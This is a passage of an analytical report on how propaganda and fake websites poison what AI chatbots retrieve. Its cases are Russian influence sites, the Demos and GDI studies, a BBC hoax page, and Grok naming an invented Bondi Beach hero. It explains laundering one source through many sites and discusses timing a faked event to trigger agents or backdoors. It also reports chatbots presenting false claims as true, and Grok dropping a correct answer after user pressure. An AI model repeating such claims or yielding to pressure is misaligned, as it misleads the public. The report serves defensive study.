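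DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) describes two sites linked to Storm-1516 whose addresses had once belonged to an Armenian news company and a travel firm. New operators registered the addresses in October and November 2025. DFRLab suggests that they wanted old addresses because search engines already had records of them and might rank them sooner than new ones.

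Operators can therefore prepare sites months in advance and start publishing when they choose. Someone planning to fake a trigger event could do the same and would not have to wait for crawlers to discover a new site. But these operators could spread their stories over weeks, while a faked event meant to activate agents at a particular hour would leave much less room for error.

### The 200,000 German pages

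Accounts of the German project differ on whether its 200,000 pages were planned or already existed. Baker and Bengani, citing the planning document of 15 January, write that the project "said 200,000 web pages were created", which reports the agency's claim without confirming it. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network* also describes the pages as created. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* puts them under a heading about plans.

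The planning file supports the first reading. According to the translation, the agency has started the servers and is still assembling the content, and the database "already holds over 200,000 pages". *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) quotes nearly the same words. However, pages in a database are not necessarily on the public web, and the file does not name any German sites. Germany's domestic intelligence agency told Bloomberg that it knew of the leak but declined to comment.

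At the target of 100 edits a month, staff would alter 1,200 of the 200,000 articles in a year, or 0.6%. The rest would presumably be ordinary copies, which might make the site look like a real encyclopedia but would add little propaganda. Google also groups similar pages, which would tend to keep the copies out of its results.

News outlets have reported the Armenian figure less faithfully. According to the file, a database holds more than 50,000 pages. JAMnews reported a goal of creating more than 50,000 websites, and Media.am reported more than 50,000 edited pages. At 100 edits a month, editing that many pages would take over 40 years.

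### Reasons to doubt the agency's numbers

The agency depends on the Kremlin for money, so it has a reason to exaggerate what it has done, and its boasting is well documented. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a promotional video from an earlier leak in which the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, appears in camouflage while captions advertise "300 media outlets" and "20 think tanks".

The agency promised that Yerevan First, a Russian-language outlet, would draw up to 2.5 million users a month, although it estimated in the same memo that the Armenian community in Russia numbered no more than 1.5 million people. But in May 2026, The Insider found that the outlet had 81 followers on the Russian social network VK, mostly staff and their acquaintances, and six on Facebook. The agency had also told the Kremlin that the site was newly launched, although its address dated from 2021.

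The World Center for Strategic Studies presents a similar discrepancy. In the planning file, the agency claims that the English version of its think tank is already online, but Laine and colleagues report that the Center's site was registered on 30 March 2026. If the file does date from January, the agency either claimed a launch that had not happened or later moved the project to a new address.

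At least one boast in the files has some basis. According to an internal report, a false story about Pashinyan buying a villa in Marseille got 10.6 million views. Nobody outside the agency has confirmed that total, but Pashinyan publicly denied the story, so it had reached Armenian politics. The story spread through social media and paid influencers, so its success is not evidence that the reference sites worked.

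### What is known about the effect on chatbots

No published test shows a chatbot citing or repeating any of the agency's reference sites. Researchers have measured how chatbots handle material from another Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, but those results don't show how chatbots handle these sites. OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless describes the campaign as "directly influencing AI outputs". Bloomberg reported plans to influence AI outputs and sites that might have helped, but it did not report that the outputs had changed.

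Experts who spoke to Baker and Bengani disagreed about whether the plan could work. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubted that a copy of the encyclopedia could succeed without many editors to keep it current. His objection is strong if the site needs regular readers, but weaker if the aim is only to get a chatbot to read a few altered pages. Even then, an out-of-date encyclopedia would be of little use for a question about breaking news.

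Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, thought English-language chatbots might resist such material. She was more worried about smaller languages, because AI companies may have too few specialists who can read them and keep manipulative sources out of training data. Armenian would be an obvious case to test, but the three sites Bloomberg found held Russian-language pages. Because those sites have been suspended, researchers can no longer test whether a chatbot would fetch them from the live web. The German sites, if they are online, have not been identified.

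## The Foundation to Battle Injustice and one source made to look like many

Researchers have tested how chatbots handle the Foundation to Battle Injustice (r-FBI), a Russian source that poses as an independent human rights group, but nobody has published such a test of the Social Design Agency's sites. The foundation claims to investigate discrimination, censorship and persecution. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary group, founded it in 2021, and the European Union and the United States have both sanctioned it.

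Many of its stories are lurid. One claims that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Another blames the country's power shortages on cryptocurrency mining by people close to President Zelensky.

### What the Demos study measured

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of how AI models respond to questions about such stories. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine argue that retrieval poisoning is already influencing the answers of leading AI services, and they use the Foundation as their main case.

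As Nilsson-Julien, in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports, the researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the Foundation's articles. They wrote prompts in English, German and French and put them to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral. This produced 3,000 answers, or four for each combination of narrative, language and company if the researchers spread them evenly. They sorted the answers into three main groups:

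| What the answer did | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Served the operation's aim, by endorsing its claims or by repeating them uncritically as part of a legitimate debate | 16.6% | 498 |
| Discussed the subject without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate | 30.9% | 927 |
| Rejected or debunked the claim in some way | 52% | 1,560 |

The 16.6% is a better measure of how often the propaganda succeeded than the sum of the first two rows, which is almost half, because the second row is hard to interpret. Miller describes the answers in that row as engaging with the Foundation's claims, while Nilsson-Julien describes them as addressing the underlying topic. An answer that repeated the mining story without naming its origin would be a much more serious failure than an accurate answer about Ukraine's power shortages that left out the Foundation's sanctions.

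All five models cited the Foundation favourably, but one may have done this far more often than the others, and an average would not show it. In the earlier study by Alyukov and colleagues, one chatbot gave most of the false answers.

Miller's label "frontier" is generous for the five models. They included GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2, all smaller and cheaper than the best models their makers offered in July 2026. NPR tested chatbots that month and found that they debunked false claims roughly three quarters of the time. NPR used different claims and questions, so the gap between its results and those of Demos does not prove that newer products are safer, but it is a reason not to apply the Demos figures to them.

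### How one source becomes many

The models' answers cited the Foundation's material through 437 different links, spread across a group of sites that reinforce one another. Miller and colleagues call this synthetic laundering, which means making one source look like many. A reader who sees links to five websites may assume that five organisations investigated a story, even though four of the sites copied the fifth.

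The number 437 counts different links, not answers, and one link could appear in a single answer or in dozens. The links also do not represent 437 separate stories. If they all led back to the ten articles in the study, there would be about 44 links per article, although some may lead to other material from the Foundation.

The cryptocurrency story shows how a claim can spread. The Foundation published what it presented as a months-long investigation into cryptocurrency mining, which means running computers to earn new coins and uses a great deal of electricity. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Observer's coverage of the study, reports that the Foundation claimed senior Ukrainian officials were involved in a large mining network at state power stations.

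When the researchers asked Mistral Small 3.2 about the claim, the model supported it and cited the Foundation's investigation. It described a "link between the critical state of Ukraine's energy system" and the activities of senior officials around Zelensky. A reader who didn't know the Foundation would have taken this for a human rights group's finding.

In that example the model cited the original source. If three connected sites had reprinted the investigation under their own names, a model searching for the subject might have retrieved all four pages and answered that several organisations had reported the mining network. The answer would have looked better supported, but the evidence would still have been one unsupported allegation. Blocking the Foundation's website would have removed only one of the four pages.

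Copies could also affect an agent that waits for a second source before it acts, because waiting gives no protection unless the agent checks whether the second source copied the first. Real news organisations usually confirm an event at different times, as their reporters reach it. Someone who controls several sites can publish on all of them at once, so a false report could appear confirmed within minutes.

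The Demos figures do not show how much the copies changed the answers. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same questions twice, once with only the original article available and once with the copies as well.

### Whether the operators were aiming at AI

Miller and colleagues define retrieval poisoning as deliberate manipulation, so their case depends partly on the site operators' intent. They audited the operation's web pages and found that 98% gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. The articles were also full of statistics, expressed little doubt and credited their claims to invented chains of sources. Miller argues that these features lead models to wrongly treat the articles as authoritative. One of the researchers told Nilsson-Julien that the Russians had surrounded the documents with hundreds of small technical details that made them visible to AI.

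The finding about permissions is the weakest part of this case. flyingpenguin's hostile blog review, *Haversack of RAG*, traces the finding to a setting called "max-snippet:-1", which lets search engines show an excerpt of any length. A standard add-on for WordPress, the website software, inserts this setting automatically. The critic also found the setting on Demos's own page announcing the study and on the Euronews article that reported it.

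Three other pages support the objection because they have the same setting in their code, and all come from organisations that study or campaign against disinformation: Demos' *Epistemic Security* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) study *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), and *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026), published by CEPA, a policy institute that opposes Russian influence. Three pages cannot show how common the setting is across the web, but they do show that it is clearly not a sign of hostile intent on its own. The 98% would be useful evidence only if ordinary sites of the same kind had the setting much less often.

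An open site can still have an advantage, whether or not anyone planned it. CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* argues that models choose sources by availability rather than credibility. Many of the best news outlets charge for access or block AI crawlers, while state outlets such as RT are free. Search engines rank pages by many other factors, so availability alone doesn't explain which sources models choose, but the difference in access is real and may be growing. According to ADM+S, an Australian research centre, many sites now block AI crawlers, and Cloudflare planned, from 15 September, to block them by default on pages with advertising.

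The invented chains of sources are better evidence of intent, because no add-on produces them by accident. They show that somebody wanted the articles to look trustworthy. But false attributions also deceive journalists and ordinary readers, and Prigozhin founded the organisation in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI models may not have been the original target. The operators may have adapted their pages for AI later. The evidence better supports the conclusion that they set out to deceive, and that AI models were among those deceived.

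### Leading questions and the missing comparison

flyingpenguin accepts that the models played along about one time in six, but attributes this to leading questions about made-up stories. A model may agree with a false claim simply because the user seems to believe it. According to the critic, NewsGuard told the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it had written prompts for its own audits so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in the question.

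The critic also notes that NewsGuard got exactly 16.6% when it tested false claims about Australia's election in May 2025, and suggests that the design of such tests produces the number. This is a poor argument, because two tests on different subjects can reach the same percentage by chance, and other NewsGuard audits have produced very different percentages.

The objection about leading questions is more serious. Researchers could settle it by making up claims similar to the Foundation's that no website had ever published, and asking about them in the same style. If the models endorsed the made-up claims just as often, the Foundation's articles would not explain the 16.6%. If the models endorsed them much less often, the articles probably explain the gap.

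Leading questions cannot explain everything, though. They might get an agreeable model to confirm a story about human meat, but GPT-4.1 Mini also linked to one of the Foundation's articles as evidence that processed human meat was going to Ukrainian army warehouses and shops. Such links show that the Foundation's material was reaching the models by some route, even if the wording of the questions increased the number of bad answers.

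flyingpenguin complains that the researchers never checked whether the models had found the articles by searching or remembered them from training. Links suggest a search, but a model can sometimes reproduce an address it saw in training. Running the same questions with web search switched off would help distinguish the two. The difference matters because only an effect that came from searching would end when the pages were gone.

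The critic also suggests data voids as an explanation, as Alyukov and colleagues did for the Pravda network. Few news organisations would write about the Foundation's wilder stories except to debunk them, so a search might return little besides the stories themselves.

flyingpenguin further objects to the source of the money. The critic names the funder as Will Perrin, who helped devise the duty of care in Britain's Online Safety Act, and says the study argues for extending regulation to language models. That is a reason to examine its recommendations closely, but it does not affect the count of answers. The critic also shares the worry of Alyukov and colleagues that exaggerated findings help propagandists, and points out that Margarita Simonyan, the head of RT, has cited Western research as proof that RT is effective.

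### The companies' replies

xAI and Google had not replied to Nilsson-Julien when the article appeared. OpenAI said that it had retired the model in the study, and that only developers could use it, through the company's programming interface, while the public used ChatGPT. This is a fair objection to any claim about what ChatGPT users see. It is less reassuring about agents, because businesses build many of them through the same kind of interface, often with smaller models to save money.

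According to InternetUA, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of public sources and cites them openly. These citations help a reader who recognises the Foundation's name, but they would help much less if the link led to a copy on an unfamiliar site.

Mistral made a similar distinction, saying that Demos had tested raw models, whose prompts and settings users control, whereas its finished product, Vibe Work, has reasoning and context scanning built in. But OECD's *French AI Chatbot Mistral Amplifies State-Sponsored Disinformation* (2026), a database entry written by AI, reports that NewsGuard found Mistral's consumer chatbot, Le Chat, repeating Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation in more than half of its tests. This suggests that a finished product is not necessarily safe, although the tests concerned a different product and different claims, so they do not show how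 Vibe Work would handle the Foundation's stories.

A person familiar with Anthropic pointed to the company's team for detecting foreign influence operations and said its model is designed to present a wide range of perspectives, especially when a source may have an agenda. That approach is sensible on disputed political questions, but it could make the problem worse here. Miller complained that the models treated baseless stories as legitimate parts of a debate, and an answer that gives the Foundation's view alongside Ukraine's does the same.

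### The trade in influencing AI answers

The "GEO" in the study's title stands for generative engine optimisation, which means making material more likely to appear in AI answers. It is the AI counterpart of search engine optimisation, and most of its customers are ordinary businesses. Miller counts more than 50 companies in the field and puts its value at $1.01 billion in 2025, projected to pass $17 billion by 2034. Hannah Perry told Nilsson-Julien that the work includes writing new pages for language models and editing material on sites such as Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

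Some commercial promotion resembles synthetic laundering. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes companies, including sellers of cannabis gummies and hair transplants, paying consultants to distribute self-promoting posts across many sites so that chatbots will recommend them. In China, software for this is sold openly for roughly $520 to $4,765 per three-month subscription, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation*. One provider claims more than 200 clients and guarantees a place among the top three results on any AI platform, although no provider controls how AI companies choose their sources.

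Miller told Nilsson-Julien that the study accuses these companies of developing methods that states could easily adopt, not of working for states. A case from the following month suggests that at least one government has already hired a company for this kind of work. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a fake American think tank that a marketing firm set up for Israel's government. In just over a week, the institute published over 100 reports without named authors, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. Orr Bueno does not measure whether any assistant changed its answers.

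## False claims on subjects that no reliable source covers

In a data void, a subject that no reliable source covers, a single page with a false story can be all a chatbot finds. One test of this in February 2026 used a joke about hot dogs, and another, published in October, used claims about the war in Ukraine.

### The hot-dog test

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, heard from the search consultant Lily Ray that companies were changing chatbots' answers just by publishing articles on their own websites. He tried it on his personal site, which gets little traffic. His article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). He ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat and put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. He made up some of the other journalists and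 included real ones with their permission.

Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. Claude reportedly did not repeat it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* suggests that Claude was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page. A system that was only slower might have repeated the story a few days later.

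Almost nobody had ever searched for hot-dog-eating journalists, so Germain's page had no competition. It also spread quickly for a page on a minor site, which search engines can take days or weeks to visit. The 24 hours is an upper limit, because nobody recorded when the page entered a search index or when a chatbot first repeated its claim. This limit is much shorter than the two weeks for the Pravda network's Azov story. The chatbots also can't have learned the claim in training, since no company trains and releases a model in a day.

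The trick doesn't always work. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that ranked her first, but the chatbot still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks his claim had more support online by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to explain that it was false. Debunking a false claim can thus add to the pages that mention it, and a chatbot may miss the denial.

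### What the companies said and what changed

Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo later asked the same kind of question, Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking of other reporters. When Gizmodo pressed for real information, ChatGPT mentioned Germain's title, described it as coming from a single misleading or humorous source, and linked to his page.

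Gizmodo took this as a sign that the companies had intervened. They may have, but several articles about the hoax were also online by then, and the chatbots may have found those. Google's summary did mention a misinformation case when Gizmodo questioned it further.

Germain had also published a second fake page, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. After the BBC article had publicised the first hoax, a Scientific American host searched for such officers while interviewing him, and Google's AI Overview still described the ones he had invented.

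In May 2026 Google expanded the definition of spam in its rules. The old definition covered tricks that deceive users or push pages up the rankings, according to Search Engine Land, a trade publication. The new one also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses". PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates the change to 15 May and notes that it added no new rules. Google called the new wording a clarification of rules it already enforced, according to Ticong's *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026). The wording gives Google clear grounds to act against a page like Germain's, but Google has to notice the page first.

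Some evidence suggests that Google has become better at handling pages on which companies rank themselves first. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, describes measurements by Ray, the consultant who had tipped off Germain. Besides measuring the fall in citations, Ray examined 100 searches for business software. Of the Google AI answers that cited a company's self-ranking page, 83% left that company out of the recommendation.

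Ray works with companies that Google has penalised, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. Her searches also concern a market with many competing pages, which makes it easier for Google to discount one company's boast than a claim about an invented contest, where there are no competing pages to compare. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google's John Mueller advised against such tactics because the company's systems would eventually catch up. That warning may deter a business that wants to keep attracting customers for years, but not someone who needs a false story to last only a day.

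### Claims found only on Kremlin-aligned sites

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on more serious subjects, chosen because Kremlin-aligned sites promote them but mainstream outlets barely cover them. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

The two models look equally bad by that measure, but they handled the claims very differently. Among the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of them, and Mistral in 20%. These percentages give the following approximate counts:

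| What the answer did | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat the claim | 38 | 37 |
| Repeated it but flagged or contradicted it | 54 | 18 |
| Repeated it without judging it | 11 | 29 |
| Presented it as true | 25 | 44 |

Claude therefore presented a claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers, and Mistral in about a third. These shares are a better measure of how often a reader would have been misled than the 70% figure, which also counts answers that clearly warned the reader. They are still far higher than the 5% of answers that supported a false claim in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, although that audit tested other chatbots and included well-covered subjects.

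GDI asked at least one question eight times. If it asked every question eight times, the 128 answers would cover only 16 questions, and a few unusual subjects could shift the result considerably.

Claude read more sources per answer than Mistral, including more state-aligned and sanctioned sites, but used fewer of them in its answers. GDI never saw Mistral read TASS, RT or Sputnik, yet Mistral presented Russian claims as true more often than Claude did. Excluding the best-known state outlets is evidently not enough to stop a chatbot from repeating such claims. Counting links can also mislead. Claude searched in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to infer its sources from the text of its answers.

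### One question, asked eight times

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye (also known as Vilne), a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. On 19 July 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced that its troops had captured the village, but GDI says they had not.

The ministry's announcements about the front line are unreliable. By late July, Russia had claimed to have taken 2,226 square kilometres of Ukrainian territory since the start of the year. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the fighting, believed it had taken 81 (Euromaidan Press, *ISW: Russia has taken just 81 km² of Ukraine this year*, 2026).

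Claude quoted the ministry's statement, then added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry and that it could not find confirmation from Ukrainian officials, ISW or other monitors. GDI counted this as repeating the claim, but a careful reader would have learned how weak the evidence was.

GDI put the same question to Mistral eight times. The wording changed every time, and the answers fell into four groups:

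- Some found no evidence of a capture and observed that ISW's reports did not list Volnoye among recently captured places.
- Some repeated the claim, attributed it to the ministry, and warned that Russia sometimes exaggerates its gains.
- Some attributed the claim to the ministry without any warning.
- Some stated as fact that Russia had taken the village.

Answers in the first and last groups treat missing information in opposite ways. One in the first group gave the lack of any mention of the village in ISW's reports as a reason to doubt the capture. One in the last group cited the lack of news that Ukrainian forces had retaken the village as if it supported the claim. But there would also be no such news if Russia had never captured Volnoye.

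Several things can cause such variation. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a small difference early in an answer can change the rest. The model may also word its search differently each time and so retrieve different pages. The language of the question also matters. In September 2026 Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) recorded Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 Russian-language answers, but for none of the 98 matching English answers. It found no meaningful difference between languages on two questions about American elections, so the effect depends on the subject.

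This is a problem for anyone who wants many agents to respond to a false report in the same way. Suppose 1,000 agents each ask one question of this kind, and their answers divide as Mistral's did across the whole GDI study. About 340 would accept the claim as true, 230 would repeat it without comment, 140 would add a warning or contradict it, and 290 would not repeat it. Even if every agent searched in the same minute, most would not treat the event as established.

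Agents that ask repeatedly are more likely to accept the claim eventually. If an agent has a 34% chance of accepting it each time, and each answer is independent of the last, it has about a 96% chance of accepting it at least once in eight attempts. An agent that checks the news every hour would probably accept the story during a working day. Variation would then spread the agents' responses over several hours but not prevent them.

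These sums apply to agents that act on a conclusion about whether the event happened. A backdoor might instead respond to the text of the report. Mistral had received the ministry's statement in every answer that attributed the claim to the ministry, including those that expressed doubt. A cautious answer therefore does not prove that a hidden behaviour would have stayed inactive.

### The exclusion list

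GDI also tested a possible remedy by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. It compared 34 matched pairs of answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers produced without the list and for one of the 34 produced with it.

The answers did not become measurably more accurate. Claude agreed with the claim in 10 of 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other. GDI considers these numbers too small to show a difference. A test of this size could also easily miss a real improvement of ten percentage points.

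If the list really had no effect, the most likely reason is that the claims were also available elsewhere. The Volnoye announcement, for example, appeared in NAMPA's *Russian Forces Liberate Volnoye in Dnepropetrovsk region* (2026), a Sputnik report on the website of a Namibian news agency, which a list of hostile Russian sites would probably not include.

That report credits the capture to the "Yug (East) battlegroup", although "yug" is Russian for "south". Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, named the Vostok group, whose name means "east". Answers from Claude and Mistral mentioned the Yug battlegroup, so their wording almost certainly came from the English-language report or a copy of it. All these versions rest on one ministry statement, so none of them is an independent source.

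DFRLab has argued that blocking offending sites while a model answers can reduce retrieval poisoning, but GDI considers blocklists only a partial solution.

NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* describes combining the exclusion of unreliable sites with a second method, which gives the model a written debunk whenever a question or answer matches a known false claim. NewsGuard sells both, so its favourable verdict needs outside confirmation. The second method could catch a false claim on a site not listed as unreliable, but only after somebody has identified and debunked the claim, which takes time when the event is newly invented.

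### Why rebuttals come late, and for whom they come soon

An invented event has no witnesses, photographs or official records for reporters to find. Nobody writes an article to say that a village has not changed hands or that a bridge is still standing until someone notices the false report, decides it deserves an answer, and checks it. Until then, the only pages on the subject are the false ones. When an emergency is real, reporters are at least already working on the story, as they were when an invented hero appeared in reports of the Bondi Beach attack.

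The speed of a rebuttal depends largely on who has a reason to write one. Russia claimed to have captured three places in July 2026, and the responses differed:

| Place | Date of claim | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Kostyantynivka, a contested city | 3 July | Ukrainian officials and Russian military bloggers disputed it on 4 and 5 July |
| Bachivsk, a small place in the Sumy region | 11 July | A Ukrainian military spokesperson had rejected it by the next day's ISW assessment |
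| Volnoye, a village | 19 July | Claude found no independent check, and ISW did not mention the village in its assessment of 20 July |

The seizure of Kostyantynivka would have been a major Russian victory, and ISW called the claim that it had happened false in its assessment of 4 July 2026. Even Russian bloggers were disputing the claim by the next day, according to ISW's assessment of 5 July. Many people were watching the city, and some of them had soldiers or reputations at stake. Bachivsk is a small place, but a claim about it also got a quick denial, according to ISW's assessment of 12 July. Importance therefore makes a rebuttal more likely but is not the only cause. By contrast, Mistral was still presenting the capture of Volnoye as fact in August.

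Somebody who fakes an event therefore has to choose between a story that many agents will find and one that will go unchallenged for longer. A report about an obscure village might go unchallenged for weeks, but few agents would search for it. A report of a bank failure or the death of a president would match many agents' searches, but the bank or the president's office could deny it within minutes, and journalists would ask them to. The invented bridge collapse falls in between, since any resident can go and look at the bridge. The false story would be most likely to mislead agents in the hours before the first denial reached the search results. Germain's test shows that a chatbot can pick up a page within a day, but the denial of an important event could arrive sooner.

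False evidence for a claim can also appear after the claim has been denied. Over two weeks after the Kostyantynivka claim, a Russian brigade published a video of its soldiers raising a flag in the city. The think tank ISW judged in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 20, 2026* (2026) that someone had altered the footage with AI. An agent that searched that day could have found both the rebuttals and what looked like new evidence for the claim.

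Rebuttals can also be too narrow. In March 2026 fake videos showed two rock stars criticising Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, and fact-checkers at CivilNet, an Armenian news outlet, exposed them. Months later Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude in three languages whether internationally known artists had criticised him. The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers. One answer from Claude named the singer Serj Tankian, who was not in the videos, and the fact-checkers could find no such criticism by him. If the answers came from the videos, which is uncertain, the rebuttal had addressed two specific fakes but not the general claim that well-known artists had criticised Pashinyan.

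## The invented hero of the Bondi Beach attack

Unlike Germain's hot-dog page, the false story of the Bondi Beach hero appeared while news organisations around the world were covering the attack. On the evening of Sunday 14 December 2025, two gunmen fired on a Hanukkah celebration at the beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, took a gun from one of them. A website set up that day credited the act to "Edward Crabtree", an invented man, and Grok gave users that name for several hours.

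Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X, where users can tag it in a conversation and get a reply. Its replies are public, so journalists could determine more precisely than in the earlier cases when the false story first appeared in a chatbot's replies.

### The night of the attack

All times below are Sydney time, and most come from Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) and Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes*.

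| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, about 6:40 pm | The attack begins |
| About 6:45 pm | Al Ahmed disarms one of the gunmen |
| About 7:45 pm | Video of him is circulating on X |
| 9:46 pm | The Crabtree article is on X by this time |
| About 11 pm | The television network 7News has named al Ahmed by this time |
| Monday, 12:20 am | Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, warns on X that the Crabtree story is AI-generated disinformation |
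| 12:25 am | Grok gives its first known false reply |
| About 1:30 am | Grok's replies begin to waver between the two names |
| 4 am | Grok is still occasionally naming Crabtree |

The site therefore had a story online about three hours after the attack began. Indicator reports that experts had also exposed the site as fake by about 11 pm. The earliest warning Startup Daily mentions is Ruser's. By either account, the right name was public more than an hour before Grok's first known mistake.

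### How Grok came to repeat the name

In at least one exchange, Grok gave the correct name before repeating the false story. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, traced the exchange, which began when two users objected to a popular post praising al Ahmed's bravery as representative of Islam. One of them asked Grok for the hero's real name, and it named al Ahmed. The other then gave it the contents of the false article, and Grok replied that Crabtree had disarmed the gunman and that the prime minister had visited him.

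This may not have been the 12:25 am reply, which Startup Daily quotes in different words and which answered a since-deleted post. So it is unclear whether Grok ever found the article through its own search. The difference affects the timing, because a chatbot can read pasted text before a crawler has found the article. The replies offer little evidence either way, since they never linked to a source and rarely named one.

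Users' corrections did not work immediately. Net FM's *The sick trick played on the world hours after Bondi shooting* reports that when one person gave Grok the right name, it replied that the name was Crabtree. After about an hour, some replies offered both names. Others then called the Crabtree story "AI-generated fake news" from a newly created website. The first of these retractions probably came before 2 am, because Startup Daily says the false reply at 4 am came hours after it.

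Grok answered each user separately, so there was no single retraction, and a correct reply to one person did not prevent a false reply to the next. It even mentioned Crabtree to a user who asked about writing a children's book.

Grok also changed its answers when users challenged it, whether or not the users were right. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that Grok described genuine footage of the attack as footage of a cyclone, and corrected this only after a user pressed it to look again. In the exchange that Information Age traced, a user's intervention led Grok to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. xAI did not explain the errors, and replied to both news organisations with "Legacy Media Lies".

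The published accounts document the Crabtree error only in Grok and do not compare it with what ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude would have answered that night, so the case does not show how many AI systems would have repeated the story. Grok may also have had little influence on people. Startup Daily's reporter thought its replies had not spread far, and that most users had tagged it to support what they already believed. Human users spread the name much more widely. Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* mentions one false post on X that had been shared over 2,000 times.

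### Signs that the site was false

The site's address closely resembled that of The Daily Aus, a real Australian news outlet, whose readers sent messages alerting it to the copy, according to The Daily Aus' *Fake Daily Aus website spreads Bondi attack disinformation*. Fact-checkers found many other reasons to distrust it:

- Someone had registered the address on the day of the attack, and Maldita.es (2025), a Spanish fact-checker, found that every article on the site dated from 14 or 15 December.
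- Many links were dead. The other news stories on the home page all led to a single article about carbon emissions, as Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, reports.
- The article put the attack at 2:47 pm on Saturday, more than a day too early. It also had the prime minister visiting Crabtree in hospital on Sunday morning, hours before the shooting.
- It quoted a former state police commissioner as if she still held the post.
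- The photograph of the supposed reporter, "Rebecca Chen", changed whenever someone reloaded the page. Marie-Laure Mathot of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF noticed this, according to EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*.
- In the article, Crabtree pinned the gunman to the ground. In the video, al Ahmed points the gun at him and the man walks away.
- Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, named al Ahmed at a press conference, and the state premier visited him in hospital, according to DW's *Fake news spreads after Bondi Beach shooting* (2025).

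A careful reader could have noticed most of these signs as soon as the article appeared, and only the last required waiting for officials. The wrong day was enough to discredit the article, since everyone following the news knew that the shooting had happened on Sunday evening.

A better-prepared author could easily remove some of the signs. A new web address is weak evidence by itself because genuine new outlets also have one, and the operators in Armenia acquired old addresses to avoid the problem. Anyone could also fix the links and the dates. The video is stronger evidence because it came from a witness and the site's author could not alter the copies already in circulation.

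Two AI-text detectors also classified the article as likely machine-written. This is weak evidence, because such detectors make mistakes and an article written with AI can still be accurate.

The author's location and motive are unknown. Several news reports placed the person who registered the site in Iceland, but Information Age found that the address belonged to a privacy service there, which hides its customers' details and said it could not access this customer's. The story suited people who disliked seeing a Muslim immigrant praised, but the author might also have wanted advertising money or attention. No published evidence shows that the author wrote it for chatbots.

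### Why the false name had an advantage

Breaking news opens a data void. In this case, for about three hours, people could watch a video of the hero but could not find a reliable report of his name. The false article appeared during that time and supplied a name, an age, a job and an interview. Ruser explained in the Australian Financial Review's *The 5 fake Bondi attack stories spread by AI and social media* (2025) that inventing information is easier than waiting for reliable sources to report it.

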